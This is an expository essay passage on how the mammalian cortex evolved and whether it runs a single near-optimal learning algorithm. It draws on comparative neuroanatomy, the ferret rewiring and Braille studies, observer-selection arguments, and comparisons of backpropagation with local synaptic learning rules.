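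In the first task, a network had to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 1,000 time steps. After 2,000 generations, the evolved networks lasted about five steps, no better than untrained ones. In the second task, networks learned which attributes belong to which items, for example that a canary can fly. The evolved networks again showed no improvement before full training. But when Midler and Vazquez trained them fully, networks with 4,000 generations of evolution reached the target in 148 passes through the data, compared with 1,597 for networks with no evolutionary history. They tested learning speed only on the second task.

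The gain took a lot of training to achieve. If each generation had 100 networks and each network trained for 100 passes, evolution used about 40 million passes to save each later learner about 1,450. About 28,000 learners would have to benefit before the passes saved equaled the passes used. A species can easily have that many descendants, but they would have to keep facing the same task.

The eLife assessment calls the evidence incomplete. One reviewer objected that the networks inherited all of their connection strengths, which the genomic bottleneck prevents. The same reviewer wanted a comparison without selection, to measure how much selection contributed, and suggested evolving the networks on many tasks before testing them on a particular one. The other reviewer thought Midler and Vazquez had rediscovered an existing method.

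The learning algorithm was the same gradient descent throughout, so the more than tenfold gain in speed came entirely from better starting strengths, which are part of a network's inductive bias. If animals benefit in a similar way, people may learn from few examples because of the starting point they inherit, and the cortex's learning algorithm could be quite ordinary.

### A rule under selection in every species and task

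Those who think the cortex is near-optimal can reply that its learning rule is under selection in every species and every task that uses it. This is a good answer to the drift barrier. If a mutation improves learning in 20 tasks, and each improvement raises fitness by 0.001 per cent, the total is 0.02 per cent, four times the barrier at an effective population of 10,000. A mutation that made the same improvement in a module used for only one of those tasks would fall below the barrier. Selection could also have refined the rule in small mammals with large populations before larger animals inherited it. At an effective population of a million, the barrier is only 0.00005 per cent.

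An animal also usually benefits from better learning within its own life, which makes learning easier for selection to improve than a trait like mutation rate. A higher mutation rate mostly harms the organisms that have it, while the benefit goes to their distant descendants. *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* reports that simulated populations on fitness landscapes with many peaks usually evolved mutation rates too low for the best long-term adaptation.

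But a rule that serves many tasks is also harder to change, for the same reason that the mammalian neck is. Suppose a mutation raises fitness by 0.001 per cent through each of 18 tasks and lowers it by 0.02 per cent through each of two others. The net loss is 0.022 per cent, so selection removes the mutation, even if later adjustments to those two tasks would have made it beneficial overall. Selection across more tasks therefore helps a rule reach a local optimum, but it can also stop the rule from moving to a better one.

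Having many species also helps, because each can search separately. *The emergence of eukaryotes as an evolutionary algorithmic phase transition* (2025) describes evolution as a huge search in which each species provides its own approximate solution. But mammal species can't normally exchange genes, so a better learning rule that arose in one lineage would benefit only that lineage and its descendants. Mammals also began with much the same cortex, so their searches started from similar places. In the valley example, requiring three mutations instead of two made the crossing more than 3,000 times slower, so separate searches by the about 6,000 mammal species alive today make up for roughly one extra mutation.

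## How evolution built the cortex from simpler structures

The mammalian cortex evolved from the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, which all vertebrates have. Brains rarely fossilise, so biologists reconstruct this history mainly by comparing living animals and their embryos. A feature that many distantly related animals share probably comes from a common ancestor. A living lizard can't stand in for that ancestor, because its brain has had as long to change as ours.

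### From a simple pallium to six layers

Fish and amphibians have a fairly simple pallium. The pallium is layered in reptiles and mammals but forms clusters of cells in birds, according to *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints*. A widely used scheme divides the embryonic pallium into four regions that develop into different adult structures. The medial region becomes the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and in mammals the dorsal region becomes the cortex. *Anatomical organization of forebrain circuits in the primate* reports that other researchers count three regions or six, and that some of them propose that every vertebrate has a dorsal region.

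This dispute affects estimates of the age of the cortex's circuit. The lamprey evidence that Cisek and Hayden describe would make it about half a billion years old. But Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, point out that later research failed to confirm an early proposal of such a circuit in bony fish, and that nobody has described one in amphibians. The laminar circuit may therefore be much younger than the pallium, which is as old as the vertebrates.

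Reptiles have a thin cortex of three layers, with most of its neurons in the middle one. In geckos, Rueda-Alaña and colleagues found that the neurons that send signals out of the cortex sit in this middle layer. The neurons that probably receive input from the thalamus, which relays sensory signals, lie mostly below them. A cortex can therefore divide jobs among its layers without having six of them.

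New neurons in a mammal's cortex migrate past the older ones and settle nearer the surface, whereas in reptiles they settle roughly inside the older ones, as *Evolving Roles of Notch Signaling in Cortical Development* describes. Mammal embryos also have many intermediate progenitors, cells that divide again before neurons form. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues found few of these cells in chicks. If a stem cell makes an intermediate progenitor that splits into two neurons, instead of making one neuron directly, each stem-cell division yields twice as many neurons.

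*Variations of telencephalic development that paved the way for neocortical evolution* (García-Moreno and Molnár, 2020) attributes the origin of the neocortex to subtle changes in early development. Such changes could thicken the cortical sheet without altering how its synapses learn. The extra layers may have helped mammals learn, for instance by providing more neurons to combine information from different areas, but anatomy alone cannot show this.

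### Copying a brain region

Whole regions of the brain can duplicate and then diverge, much as genes do. One example is the cerebellar nuclei, clusters of neurons that carry the cerebellum's output to the rest of the brain. Jawless vertebrates such as lampreys have none, sharks and amphibians have one pair, reptiles and birds have two, and mammals have three. This pattern suggests that all the nuclei derive from a single ancestral pair.

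Kebschull, Richman and colleagues (2020) tested this idea in *Cerebellar nuclei evolved by repeatedly duplicating a conserved cell-type set* by recording which genes were active in more than 10,000 individual neurons from mice, chickens and humans. They also mapped where the cells lay in mice and chickens, and traced their output fibres in mice.

The repeating unit is the subnucleus, and each nucleus consists of one or more of them. In mice and chickens, every subnucleus contains the same five classes of neuron. Three classes are inhibitory (they make the cells they contact less active) and two are excitatory (they make them more active). Three of the chicken's four subnuclei have direct counterparts in the mouse. Kebschull and colleagues conclude that evolution repeatedly copied an ancestral set of cells.

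The excitatory neurons then changed much more than the inhibitory ones. In mice, the inhibitory types are the same in all three nuclei, but the excitatory neurons form 15 types, each found in only one nucleus. The output fibres also shifted, so different nuclei often connect to neighbouring patches of the same target.

In humans, the lateral nucleus is 17 times larger than either of the other two, and the samples from it contained only one of the two classes of excitatory neurons. In mice, neurons of that class send signals through the thalamus mainly to the outer side of the frontal cortex. The human nucleus may therefore have grown along with the frontal cortex, though researchers can't trace these fibres in people with the method used in mice.

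"Duplication" describes the result but not how it happens. An embryo might copy an early stem cell, or a new chemical gradient might divide an enlarged region in two. Kebschull's laboratory is now studying amphibians and lungfish to work out what the ancestral nucleus contained, according to *Conference Report*. *Morphological development of the dorsal hindbrain in an elasmobranch fish (Leucoraja erinacea)* suggests that the cerebellum itself arose in a similar way, when the genetic programme for a simpler hindbrain structure duplicated or expanded.

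A copied region starts with the original's cell types and probably their learning rules. Copying can therefore add capacity and new connections quickly without changing the learning algorithm. Similarly, the cortex's excitatory neurons differ more between areas than its inhibitory neurons do, but this does not prove that cortical areas arose by duplication.

### Growing a larger sheet

Evolution can also enlarge a region by letting its precursor cells divide for longer. *Linked regularities in the development and evolution of mammalian brains* (Finlay and Darlington, 1995) analysed 131 species of primates, bats and insectivores and found that the size of the whole brain predicts the sizes of its parts very well. It also found that the parts of the brain form in much the same order across mammals, and that those formed last grow most as brains get bigger.

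Timing could produce this pattern. Suppose the precursors of an early region double once a day for 10 days, and those of a late region for 14 days. Starting from one cell each, the regions end up with about 1,000 and 16,000 cells. If the whole schedule is 50% longer in a larger species, the precursors double 15 and 21 times, producing about 33,000 and 2.1 million cells. This single change gives the early region 32 times as many cells and the late one 128 times as many. Real precursors do not all keep doubling, but a longer period of division has the same kind of effect.

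The cortex is one of the late-developing regions. Finlay and Darlington inferred that selection for almost any ability would probably enlarge most of the brain together. Finlay, Darlington and Nicastro (2001) later analysed 131 mammals in *Developmental structure in brain evolution* and found that, for 9 of 11 brain structures, the tendency to vary together mattered more than body size or taxonomic group. Selection for better balance in the trees might have given primates a bigger cortex as a side effect. If so, the size of the cortex is poor evidence of how strongly selection favoured general learning.

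Two of the 11 structures did not fit this pattern. Brain proportions differ between groups of mammals, though they stay fairly constant within a group. Lee (2001) reports in *Evolution of mammalian brains* that humans and lemurs have similar proportions despite their great difference in size. This finding does not fit easily with disproportionate growth in late-developing regions, but it too suggests that primates enlarged an existing plan.

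The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel provided more direct evidence by counting neurons. Her method dissolves brain tissue into a suspension of cell nuclei, and researchers then count a sample of the nuclei. In 2009 she and her colleagues reported about 86 billion neurons in the human brain, including 69 billion in the cerebellum and 16 billion in the cortex. The cortical count is somewhat lower than the 20 billion that Cannell cites.

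The mouse cortex has about 14 million neurons, and the human cortex has more than a thousand times as many. If the number of precursor cells doubled with each round of division, ten extra rounds would account for the difference.

Adding neurons enlarges the brain much more in some animals than in others. In rodents, neurons get larger as their number increases, and Herculano-Houzel estimates that a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 35 kilograms. In primates, average neuron size increases little as neurons are added. A primate brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh roughly what a human brain does, so by this measure the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain.

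This supports Cannell's reply to Yudkowsky that the brain's software for general intelligence is older than our species. But the primate advantage that Herculano-Houzel found is in hardware, and counting neurons cannot detect a change in how synapses learn. The learning algorithm could have improved in humans while the number of neurons stayed as expected.

### Similar circuits from different cells

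Birds are a better test of whether the cortex's circuit evolved more than once. In the 1960s, the anatomist Harvey Karten found that circuits in a part of the bird pallium called the dorsal ventricular ridge resemble those of the mammalian cortex, and he concluded that birds and mammals had inherited them from a common ancestor. Luis Puelles later found that the ridge and the cortex develop from different regions of the embryo, and concluded that they had evolved separately.

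Both circuits have three main stages. One group of excitatory neurons receives sensory signals from the thalamus, a second combines information, and a third sends the results to other parts of the brain. Three papers published together in *Science* in February 2025 compared the cells involved.

Rueda-Alaña and colleagues injected chick and gecko embryos with a chemical that labels dividing cells. Neurons that formed around the time of the injection kept the label, so the researchers could later see where they had settled and compare the order in which they formed with the known sequence in mice. In mammals, output neurons form early and the neurons that combine information form last, but in the chick's dorsal ventricular ridge, input neurons form first. Another part of the chick pallium, the hyperpallium, develops from the same embryonic region as the mammalian cortex, but when a neuron forms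 there does not predict its role.

Geckos seem to have both sequences, a mammal-like one in their dorsal cortex and a bird-like one in their ventricular ridge. This result is tentative because it comes from eight embryos and the team did no statistical tests.

The team also compared gene activity in about 3,100 chick neurons and 3,600 mouse neurons that had formed early. When a computer sorted the combined cells into groups by similarity, four of the six excitatory groups came almost entirely from one species, but none of the four inhibitory groups did.

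Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, which compares an atlas of cell types in the chicken pallium with data from mice and reptiles. Birds share most of their inhibitory cell types with the other groups. Excitatory neurons in and around the hippocampus are also similar, but most other excitatory neurons have diverged. The two papers are not fully independent, because Fernando García-Moreno helped direct both, according to the University of the Basque Country's *Birds Have Developed Complex Brains Independently from Mammals* (2025).

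The third paper, *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* (Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues, 2025), used deep learning to compare stretches of DNA that control which genes a cell uses in mammals and birds. The inhibitory neurons again matched closely, while the excitatory ones varied in similarity. The closest excitatory match was between neurons in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex and those in the bird's mesopallium, which lies outside the basic three-stage circuit.

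Rueda-Alaña and colleagues favour separate evolution but admit that their methods cannot rule out inheritance. They assume that an inherited circuit should still develop in the same way. If its development can change while its function stays the same, the common ancestor may already have had the circuit. Some older evidence also fits inheritance. *A common developmental plan for neocortical gene-expressing neurons in the pallium* (Suzuki and Hirata, 2014) reports that chickens have neurons that use the same genes as neurons in particular layers of the mammalian cortex. Experts still disagree about the 2025 results. Maria Tosches, who studies brain development at Columbia University, told Quanta Magazine that Puelles was right, while Onur Güntürkün, a former member of Karten's laboratory, thought the results fitted Karten's ideas better.

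### A good design or an easy one

If birds and mammals did evolve the circuit separately, it may be an especially good design. It may instead have been easy to evolve, because both groups started with a pallium, a thalamus and many of the same inhibitory neurons.

Suppose a lineage that evolves complex cognition has a 90 per cent chance of ending up with this circuit if it is by far the best design, and an 80 per cent chance if it is only the easiest to build. Birds and mammals would then both have it 81 per cent of the time in the first case and 64 per cent in the second. If there were instead a hundred equally good and equally easy designs, the two groups would match only 1 per cent of the time. The match is therefore strong evidence against coincidence, but only weak evidence that the circuit is the best design rather than the easiest to build.

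Rueda-Alaña and colleagues used a mathematical model to look for shared constraints. They added simulated neurons to a randomly connected network in the order seen in either mice or chicks, and the two resulting networks developed similar spontaneous activity. They take this as a sign that evolution shaped both circuits for similar functions. But the simulated networks did not learn anything, so the result cannot show that either circuit is good at learning.

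Tosches told Quanta Magazine that there are "limited degrees of freedom" for building an intelligent brain, at least within vertebrates. Octopuses solve puzzles and escape from tanks with brain structures that look nothing like ours. Flexible behaviour therefore doesn't require the three-stage circuit, though octopuses might learn less efficiently than crows.

Bird brains also show that advanced cognition does not require a six-layered sheet. Güntürkün said that a bird with a 10-gram brain does "pretty much the same" as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram one. Part of the explanation is that parrots and songbirds pack far more neurons into each gram of brain than most mammals do. The similarity in cognition is strong evidence against the idea that the mammalian layout is uniquely good. The 2025 studies do not show whether birds and mammals use the same learning algorithm, because they compared cells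 and circuits, not the rules by which synapses change.

### Why our own ancestry is biased evidence

The existence of the human brain is poor evidence that selection reliably finds good learning algorithms, because people can study evolution only on a planet where it has produced someone able to study it. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) suppose that human-level intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. Intelligent beings on such a planet would still find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if intelligence evolved on most planets with life.

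The bias affects every step that our intelligence required, but not traits that intelligent observers could do without. Shulman and Bostrom use echolocation as an example. Suppose that, before looking, we think it equally likely that echolocating animals exist on 1 per cent or on 100 per cent of planets with observers like us. Finding echolocating bats on Earth then makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first. Similarly, if an ability also evolved independently outside our own line, that is evidence that it is not extremely hard to evolve.

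The octopus is a particularly useful comparison because it evolved complex learning and tool use separately from humans. The last common ancestor of the two lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system. Elephants are a less useful comparison because they and humans inherited their cortex from the same early mammals.

The value of birds as evidence depends on the dispute between Karten and Puelles. If birds evolved their circuit separately, then such a circuit is probably not very hard to evolve from an early reptile-like brain. If birds and mammals inherited it, it arose only once, in our line, and its origin could have taken extraordinary luck.

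Traits that evolved separately can still depend on the same lucky event in a shared ancestor. Eyes evolved many times, but all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the animals' common ancestor already had. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that some obscure mechanism in the common ancestor of humans and octopuses may likewise have been essential for intelligence and very hard to evolve. A rule for changing synapses is an obvious candidate. They also warn that an octopus or a crow may use algorithms that would not scale up to human intelligence, much as chess programs that beat every human cannot easily do other tasks.

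This reasoning depends on treating ourselves as a random sample of all observers. A rival principle, the Self-Indication Assumption, also favours hypotheses on which more observers like us exist. It therefore makes easy evolution overwhelmingly likely with almost no evidence from the fossil record. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will find this objectionable.

The timing of evolution is another clue. Shulman and Bostrom describe an analogy from the economist Robin Hanson in which people have one hour to pick several locks by trial and error, and we hear only about those who succeed. In the successful attempts, a lock that normally takes ten hours opens about as quickly as one that normally takes a million years. By the same reasoning, hard evolutionary steps should be spread fairly evenly over Earth's history.

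If there were seven such steps and we have only just completed the last, the other six would fall at random over the past 4.5 billion years. The chance that at least one of them fell in the 6 million years since our lineage split from that of chimpanzees would be less than 1 per cent. For the 320 million years since our lineage split from that of birds, the chance would be about 36 per cent. The timing is therefore fairly good evidence that the human brain did not need a series of lucky breakthroughs after the split from chimpanzees, but it is much weaker evidence about the origin of the cortex.

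All of this evidence concerns how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Observers can exist only if their ancestors had a good enough learning algorithm, which could still be far from the best.

### Did specialised modules come first?

There is only weak evidence that early animals had fixed, specialised modules and that mammals later added general learning. Jacob's picture of a neocortex on top of older emotional machinery suggests this sequence.

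Animals learned associations long before there was a cortex. Sea slugs, fruit flies and honeybees can all learn that one event predicts another, and so can some animals without a centralised brain. In 2023, Gaëlle Botton-Amiot and colleagues reported that sea anemones had learned to associate a light with an electric shock, and Jan Bielecki and colleagues reported that box jellyfish had learned to avoid obstacles after bumping into them. The ancestors of these animals split from ours more than 500 million years ago. Associative learning either is older than that split or evolved more than once, and either way it does not depend on a mammalian brain.

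However, such learning forms some associations more easily than others. In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water accompanied by light and noise. Rats that then became ill learned to avoid the flavour, while rats that received shocks learned to avoid the light and noise. This is a useful inductive bias, because food is more likely than a flash of light to cause illness. A learning mechanism can therefore be ancient and widely applicable and still have specialised assumptions built in.

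Duplication produces specialised regions from copies of an older one, so some modules may be more recent than the general mechanisms they use, contrary to the assumption that modules came first. Kebschull and colleagues suggest that duplication naturally leads to modular circuits, with dense connections inside each copied unit and sparser ones between units.

The cerebellum, once thought to specialise in movement, grew along with the cortex. *Cellular development and evolution of the mammalian cerebellum* reports that cerebellar neurons increased in number as the neocortex expanded, and that the genetic programmes for their main types have stayed largely the same for at least 160 million years. Herculano-Houzel's counts show roughly four cerebellar neurons for each cortical neuron across many mammals, though elephants have more than forty.

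In Scientific American's *Evolution Did Not Snap the Brain Together like LEGOS*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes says this joint growth implies that the division between thinking and acting is artificial in evolutionary terms. The article contrasts the evolved modularity view, which likens the mind to a Swiss Army knife, with a newer comparison to the human hand, a single tool with many uses.

The joint growth of the cortex and cerebellum is good evidence that mammals did not simply add a thinking cortex to a finished movement system. It is weaker evidence that either structure is general-purpose, since hearts and lungs also grow together but do different jobs. Development may also explain part of the pattern. According to Charvet (2017), the cortex and cerebellum both produce neurons for longer than regions such as the thalamus, so a longer developmental schedule would enlarge both even if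 selection favoured only one.

A weaker version of the sequence could still be true. Mammals with large brains may rely more on learning, and less on innate behaviour, than their ancestors did. Neuron counts and gene activity cannot show whether this is true, because a large cortex could contain many innate skills. To find out, researchers would have to compare what newborn animals of many species can do without experience, and how widely each species can apply what it later learns.

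## Whether the cortex uses one learning algorithm, and which

In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that every part of the cortex carries out the same basic operation. The areas for hearing, touch, movement and language have much the same layers, cell types and connections, and he thought they do different jobs only because they connect to different things. The LessWrong post *How uniform is the neocortex?* quotes Jeff Hawkins's summary of this idea from his book *On Intelligence*. According to Hawkins, Mountcastle thought that genes determine the pathways between areas, which differ from species to species.

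Only a learning rule shared across the cortex would have been under selection in every task. If areas learn by different rules, some rules could be near-optimal and others mediocre.

### Ferrets with rewired brains

The best-known evidence for Mountcastle's proposal comes from ferrets whose auditory cortex was made to receive visual signals. Signals from the eye and the ear normally pass through separate parts of the thalamus on their way to the cortex. When the ferrets were one day old, researchers destroyed one of the retina's usual targets in the midbrain and cut the ear's input to the auditory part of the thalamus. Fibres from the retina then grew into the auditory thalamus, and its intact connections to the auditory cortex carried the visual signals there. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* reports that similar operations can also send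 retinal fibres into the part of the thalamus that relays touch.

Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, imaged the auditory cortex of four such ferrets as adults while the animals viewed striped patterns. In a normal visual cortex, each neuron responds best to edges at a particular angle, which tends to be similar for neighbouring neurons. Patches for all the angles meet at points called pinwheels, like slices of a cake. The rewired auditory cortex also had patches and pinwheels, and its neurons were as sharply tuned as those in normal visual cortex. The auditory cortex of two normal ferrets did not respond to the stripes.

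However, the map was less orderly than a normal one. It had 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre, compared with 4.5 in visual cortex, and its patches were larger and less regularly spaced. The sideways connections between neurons had also changed only partly. A small injection of tracer revealed about 12 clusters of connected cells in both rewired and visual cortex, but only 4 in normal auditory cortex. The clusters in rewired cortex were smaller than those in auditory cortex and, on average, larger than those in visual cortex. The remaining differences may be due to the tissue's origin or to its input, because most of the rerouted fibres did not come from the class of retinal cells that normally supplies visual cortex.

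A companion experiment by von Melchner, Pallas and Sur tested whether the ferrets could see with this cortex. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains that the team rewired only one half of each brain, then trained the ferrets to go one way for a sound and the other way for a light that the normal half could see. When a light appeared where only the rewired half could detect it, the ferrets went the way they had learned to go for a light. They could also tell wide stripes from narrow ones using the rewired pathway, but could not resolve stripes as fine as they could with normal vision.

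Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, accept that the ferrets used the rewired cortex to respond to light, because destroying it severely impaired their responses to light but not to sound. But they deny that it had acquired a new kind of computation. Detecting a light does not require neurons tuned to angles, and nobody showed that the ferrets used that tuning for anything. (Telling wide stripes from narrow ones takes more than detection, but it requires judging width rather than angle.) Makin and Krakauer also point out that auditory and visual cortex are already similar, and that prefrontal cortex might not have adapted as they did. They favour the explanation Sur's team suggested, that primary sensory areas perform similar operations on whatever input they receive. This is close to Mountcastle's proposal, but limited to the sensory areas.

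*How uniform is the neocortex?* raises a different objection, though it ends up largely favouring uniformity. Cortical tissue might contain several innate programmes, one of which starts when visual signals arrive, much as stem cells start out alike and then develop according to their surroundings. The ferret experiments cannot rule this out, because ferrets evolved to see. A better test would use a skill for which evolution cannot have supplied a programme.

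### The visual cortex of blind people

Braille is such a skill. Practised readers can take in 7.5 characters a second, and brain scans of blind readers show activity in the visual cortex while they read. To test whether this activity contributes to reading, researchers have used magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt a patch of cortex. In one study that Makin and Krakauer describe, pulses at the back of the head doubled the number of errors.

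They give several reasons for caution. The pulses caused more errors over the visual cortex than over the touch area for the reading hand, which would be odd if the visual cortex had merely taken over some of that area's work. Pulses over the visual cortex also impair blind people's processing of word meanings, so the errors may have had little to do with touch. And the effects of a pulse spread beyond its target.

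Later work found most of the non-visual activity in higher visual areas, which respond to some touch and sound in sighted people too. These areas keep their specialities when the input comes from touch. An area that responds to the sight of body parts in sighted people responds to the feel of hand shapes in blind people. Sighted people who learn to read Braille by touch activate the area that recognises printed words.

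This is good evidence that a blind person's visual cortex isn't blank tissue that can take on any job, but it is much weaker evidence against a shared learning algorithm. Inherited connections could determine where a speciality develops, while experience forms its circuits. The area for printed words may be an example. It lies in much the same place in different readers, yet it cannot have evolved for reading, because writing is only about 5,000 years old.

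Evidence from restored sight is harder to reconcile with a cortex that learns nearly everything. Surgeons have removed dense cataracts from children as old as 12 who were born with them. The children could see something immediately, and they were susceptible to the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines make one of two equal bars look longer. Unless they learned this from light that leaked through the cataracts, some visual circuits must develop without visual experience. Makin and Krakauer cite a study of fish in which working visual circuits formed without any neural activity during development, but fish have no neocortex, so the result may not apply to the human cortex.

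### The case against a uniform cortex

In *The atoms of neural computation*, Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014) asked whether the search for a single repeated circuit was misguided. Nearly four decades after the idea was proposed, neuroscientists still disagreed about whether such a circuit existed. Marcus and his co-authors also doubted that a uniform design could explain language and abstract thought. They noted that artificial networks were good at recognising images and speech but had made little progress with reasoning or understanding language.

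The argument from AI has since reversed. Neural networks trained by one general method, backpropagation, now handle language and reasoning, not only images. So one learning algorithm can be enough for all these skills, though the cortex might still use several.

The sceptics have better evidence from brain damage. Makin and Krakauer report that most babies who have a stroke around the time of birth develop lifelong disabilities. If any piece of cortex could learn any skill, these babies should recover well, because they have their whole lives to learn. Language is a partial exception, since some children with damage to the left side of the brain go on to speak normally, using the matching areas on the right. But those areas already take part in language in healthy people, and early damage on the right can impair language too.

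*How uniform is the neocortex?* cites a more dramatic case, a man who lost the left half of his brain at age five but later graduated from college and had above-average intelligence. His recovery shows that the remaining half can sometimes do far more than usual. The poor outcomes are more typical, but they have another possible explanation. Strokes often destroy the fibres between areas as well as the cortex, and even with an excellent learning algorithm, healthy tissue can't learn a skill if the relevant signals never reach it.

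Experiments on deaf cats also suggest that inputs matter a great deal. Researchers can temporarily switch off a patch of cortex by cooling it. In three cats deafened soon after birth, cooling an area that normally locates sounds left the animals almost unable to locate lights on the opposite side. Cooling the same area in hearing cats did not affect their vision. In the deaf cats, the area seems to have kept its function of locating things but switched from sounds to lights. But cooling the deaf cats' primary auditory cortex had no effect on their vision.

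Makin and Krakauer take this as evidence that primary areas cannot change their role, even in an animal born deaf. But the ferrets' primary auditory cortex responded to light and guided behaviour after surgery gave it strong visual input. So the deaf cats' primary auditory cortex may have lacked the connections for vision rather than the ability to learn it.

### One algorithm with different settings

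Steven Byrnes accepts that cortical areas differ, but thinks one algorithm could run throughout the cortex with different settings and inputs. In an early reply to Marcus and his co-authors, which he has since marked as containing mistakes, he compared the density of particular neuron types in an area to the settings an engineer chooses before training a network. He also allowed for an innate large-scale wiring plan. He expected that visual cortex could control movement if it were connected to the muscles, though less well than motor cortex.

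Marcus and his co-authors listed ten computations that they thought the cortex performs, including working memory and putting events in sequence. Byrnes replied that an algorithm that builds, combines and compares predictive models could do all ten. Working memory, for example, might consist of models that fade gradually after use. But nobody has built such an algorithm and tested it on all ten.

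The uniformity claim also needs a limit on what counts as a setting. Suppose each synapse changes by *a* times the amount that Hebb's rule gives, plus *b* times the amount that would correct an error. An area with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 learns only from neurons being active together, and an area with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1 learns only from mistakes. If these count as two settings of the same algorithm, then so do any two algorithms. The claim means something only if settings can change things like the speed of learning but not the kind of information that synapses use.

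Some variety among neurons may even be part of a single design. Duarte and Morrison (2019), in *Leveraging heterogeneity for neural computation with fading memory*, simulated a circuit of 2,500 neurons based on layers 2 and 3 of the cortex. When they gave the neurons varied properties, drawn from experimental data, the circuit could compute much more than when all neurons of a type were identical. The simulation tested variety within a circuit, so it offers little evidence about why whole areas differ.

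Granier and colleagues propose that cortical areas share a few blueprints, each specifying which cell types connect to which, and that these can account for most cortical wiring. If there are 10 cell types, a blueprint is a table of 100 entries, with a row for each sending type and a column for each receiving type. Describing all 10,000 links within and between 100 areas separately would take a million entries. Three blueprints (one for connections inside an area, one for signals going forward and one for feedback) would take only 300, plus a label for each link. The real cortex probably needs more than three, but such a short description would suit a genome that is far too small to list every connection.

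Granier and colleagues think the repetition suggests a single algorithm. But their framework gives each kind of connection its own learning function and leaves open how many different rules there are. To find out, neuroscientists need to know how individual synapses learn.

### What backpropagation computes

Almost all powerful artificial networks learn by backpropagation, so it is the obvious learning rule to compare with the brain's. Suppose three neurons form a chain, and each neuron after the first has an activity equal to the previous neuron's activity times the strength of the connection between them. The first neuron has activity 1, the first connection has strength 0.5 and the second has strength 2. The second neuron's activity is therefore 0.5, and the third neuron's activity, which is the network's output, is 1. The correct output is 1.5, so the network's output is 0.5 too low.

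Backpropagation calculates how much a small change in each connection would affect the output. Adding 0.01 to the second connection would raise the output by 0.005, because the middle neuron is only half active. Adding 0.01 to the first would raise the middle neuron by 0.01, which the second connection would double to 0.02. The first connection has four times as much influence, so it gets four times as large a change. With a step size of 0.1 and a shortfall of 0.5, the first connection grows by 0.1 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.1 and the second by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025. The output rises to 0.6 × 2.025 ≈ 1.22, which removes over 40 per cent of the shortfall in one step. In a large network, the same calculation runs backwards from the output, layer by layer, and covers every connection in one pass.

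The change to the first connection depended on the strength of the second. A computer can look this up, but a synapse has no obvious way to measure another synapse further along the pathway. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, 2026) lists this problem among three standard reasons for thinking brains cannot use backpropagation: feedback connections would have to match the forward ones in strength, an error signal would have to travel back through the whole network, and the forward and backward passes would have to happen at different times. Francis Crick made the sceptical case in 1989, and many neuroscientists still accept it.

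In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that simple networks can learn without matching feedback strengths, using fixed random ones instead. This method, called feedback alignment, has worked less well on images. In a small test by Leutenegger, a network trained this way classified 39 per cent of images correctly, compared with 75 per cent for one trained with backpropagation and 10 per cent for an untrained network.

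Hebb's rule avoids all three difficulties because each synapse changes based only on the activity of the two neurons it joins. But the rule doesn't use any information about errors. It can pick out things that tend to occur together, but the resulting changes won't necessarily help a many-layered network do its task.

### Learning from the change between prediction and outcome

Synapses might get the benefit of backpropagation from local signals alone if the error appeared as a change in activity over time. O'Reilly (2026), in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, argues that the cortex works this way and that no other current theory explains cortical learning at every level, from the mathematics to the chemistry.

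The proposed cycle lasts about a fifth of a second. In the first half, neurons in layer 6 of many cortical areas send a large number of fairly weak signals to the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus that exchanges signals with the cortex. Together, these signals produce a pattern of activity that represents a prediction of what will happen next. In the second half, a few layer 5 neurons in a lower area fire in bursts. Their connections to the pulvinar are few but very strong, so their signals replace the prediction with a pattern that represents what actually happened.

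The pulvinar sends each pattern in turn back to the cortex, rather than subtracting one from the other. Cortical areas are connected in both directions, so a surprise in one area changes activity in others. If a neuron's activity rises between the two phases, it was less active than the outcome required, and if it falls, the neuron was too active. O'Reilly showed in 1996 that these changes approximate the error signals backpropagation would compute.

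Each synapse then has to respond to the change. Jang, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative*, write the rule as

Δ*w* = *x*⁺*y*⁺ − *x*⁻*y*⁻,

where *x* and *y* are the activities of the sending and receiving neurons, the minus sign marks the prediction phase and the plus sign marks the outcome phase. If the sending neuron stays at 0.5 while the receiving neuron rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the connection changes by 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. If both stay at 0.9, it does not change at all, whereas Hebb's rule would strengthen it a good deal.

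O'Reilly suggests that two enzymes in the synapse, CaMKII and DAPK1, do the subtraction. Both respond to calcium, which enters when the neurons are active. CaMKII promotes strengthening and DAPK1 promotes weakening. If CaMKII responds faster, it mostly reflects recent activity, while DAPK1 still reflects the earlier phase. Rising activity would then strengthen the synapse and falling activity would weaken it.

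The equation also helps with the problem of matching strengths. Swapping *x* and *y* leaves it unchanged, so if two neurons connect to each other, both connections change by the same amount, without any need to measure one to adjust the other. But this matches individual connections only where the same two neurons connect in both directions. Granier and colleagues describe forward and feedback signals between areas as coming from two largely separate populations of neurons. Between areas, the match might therefore hold only roughly, between groups of neurons.

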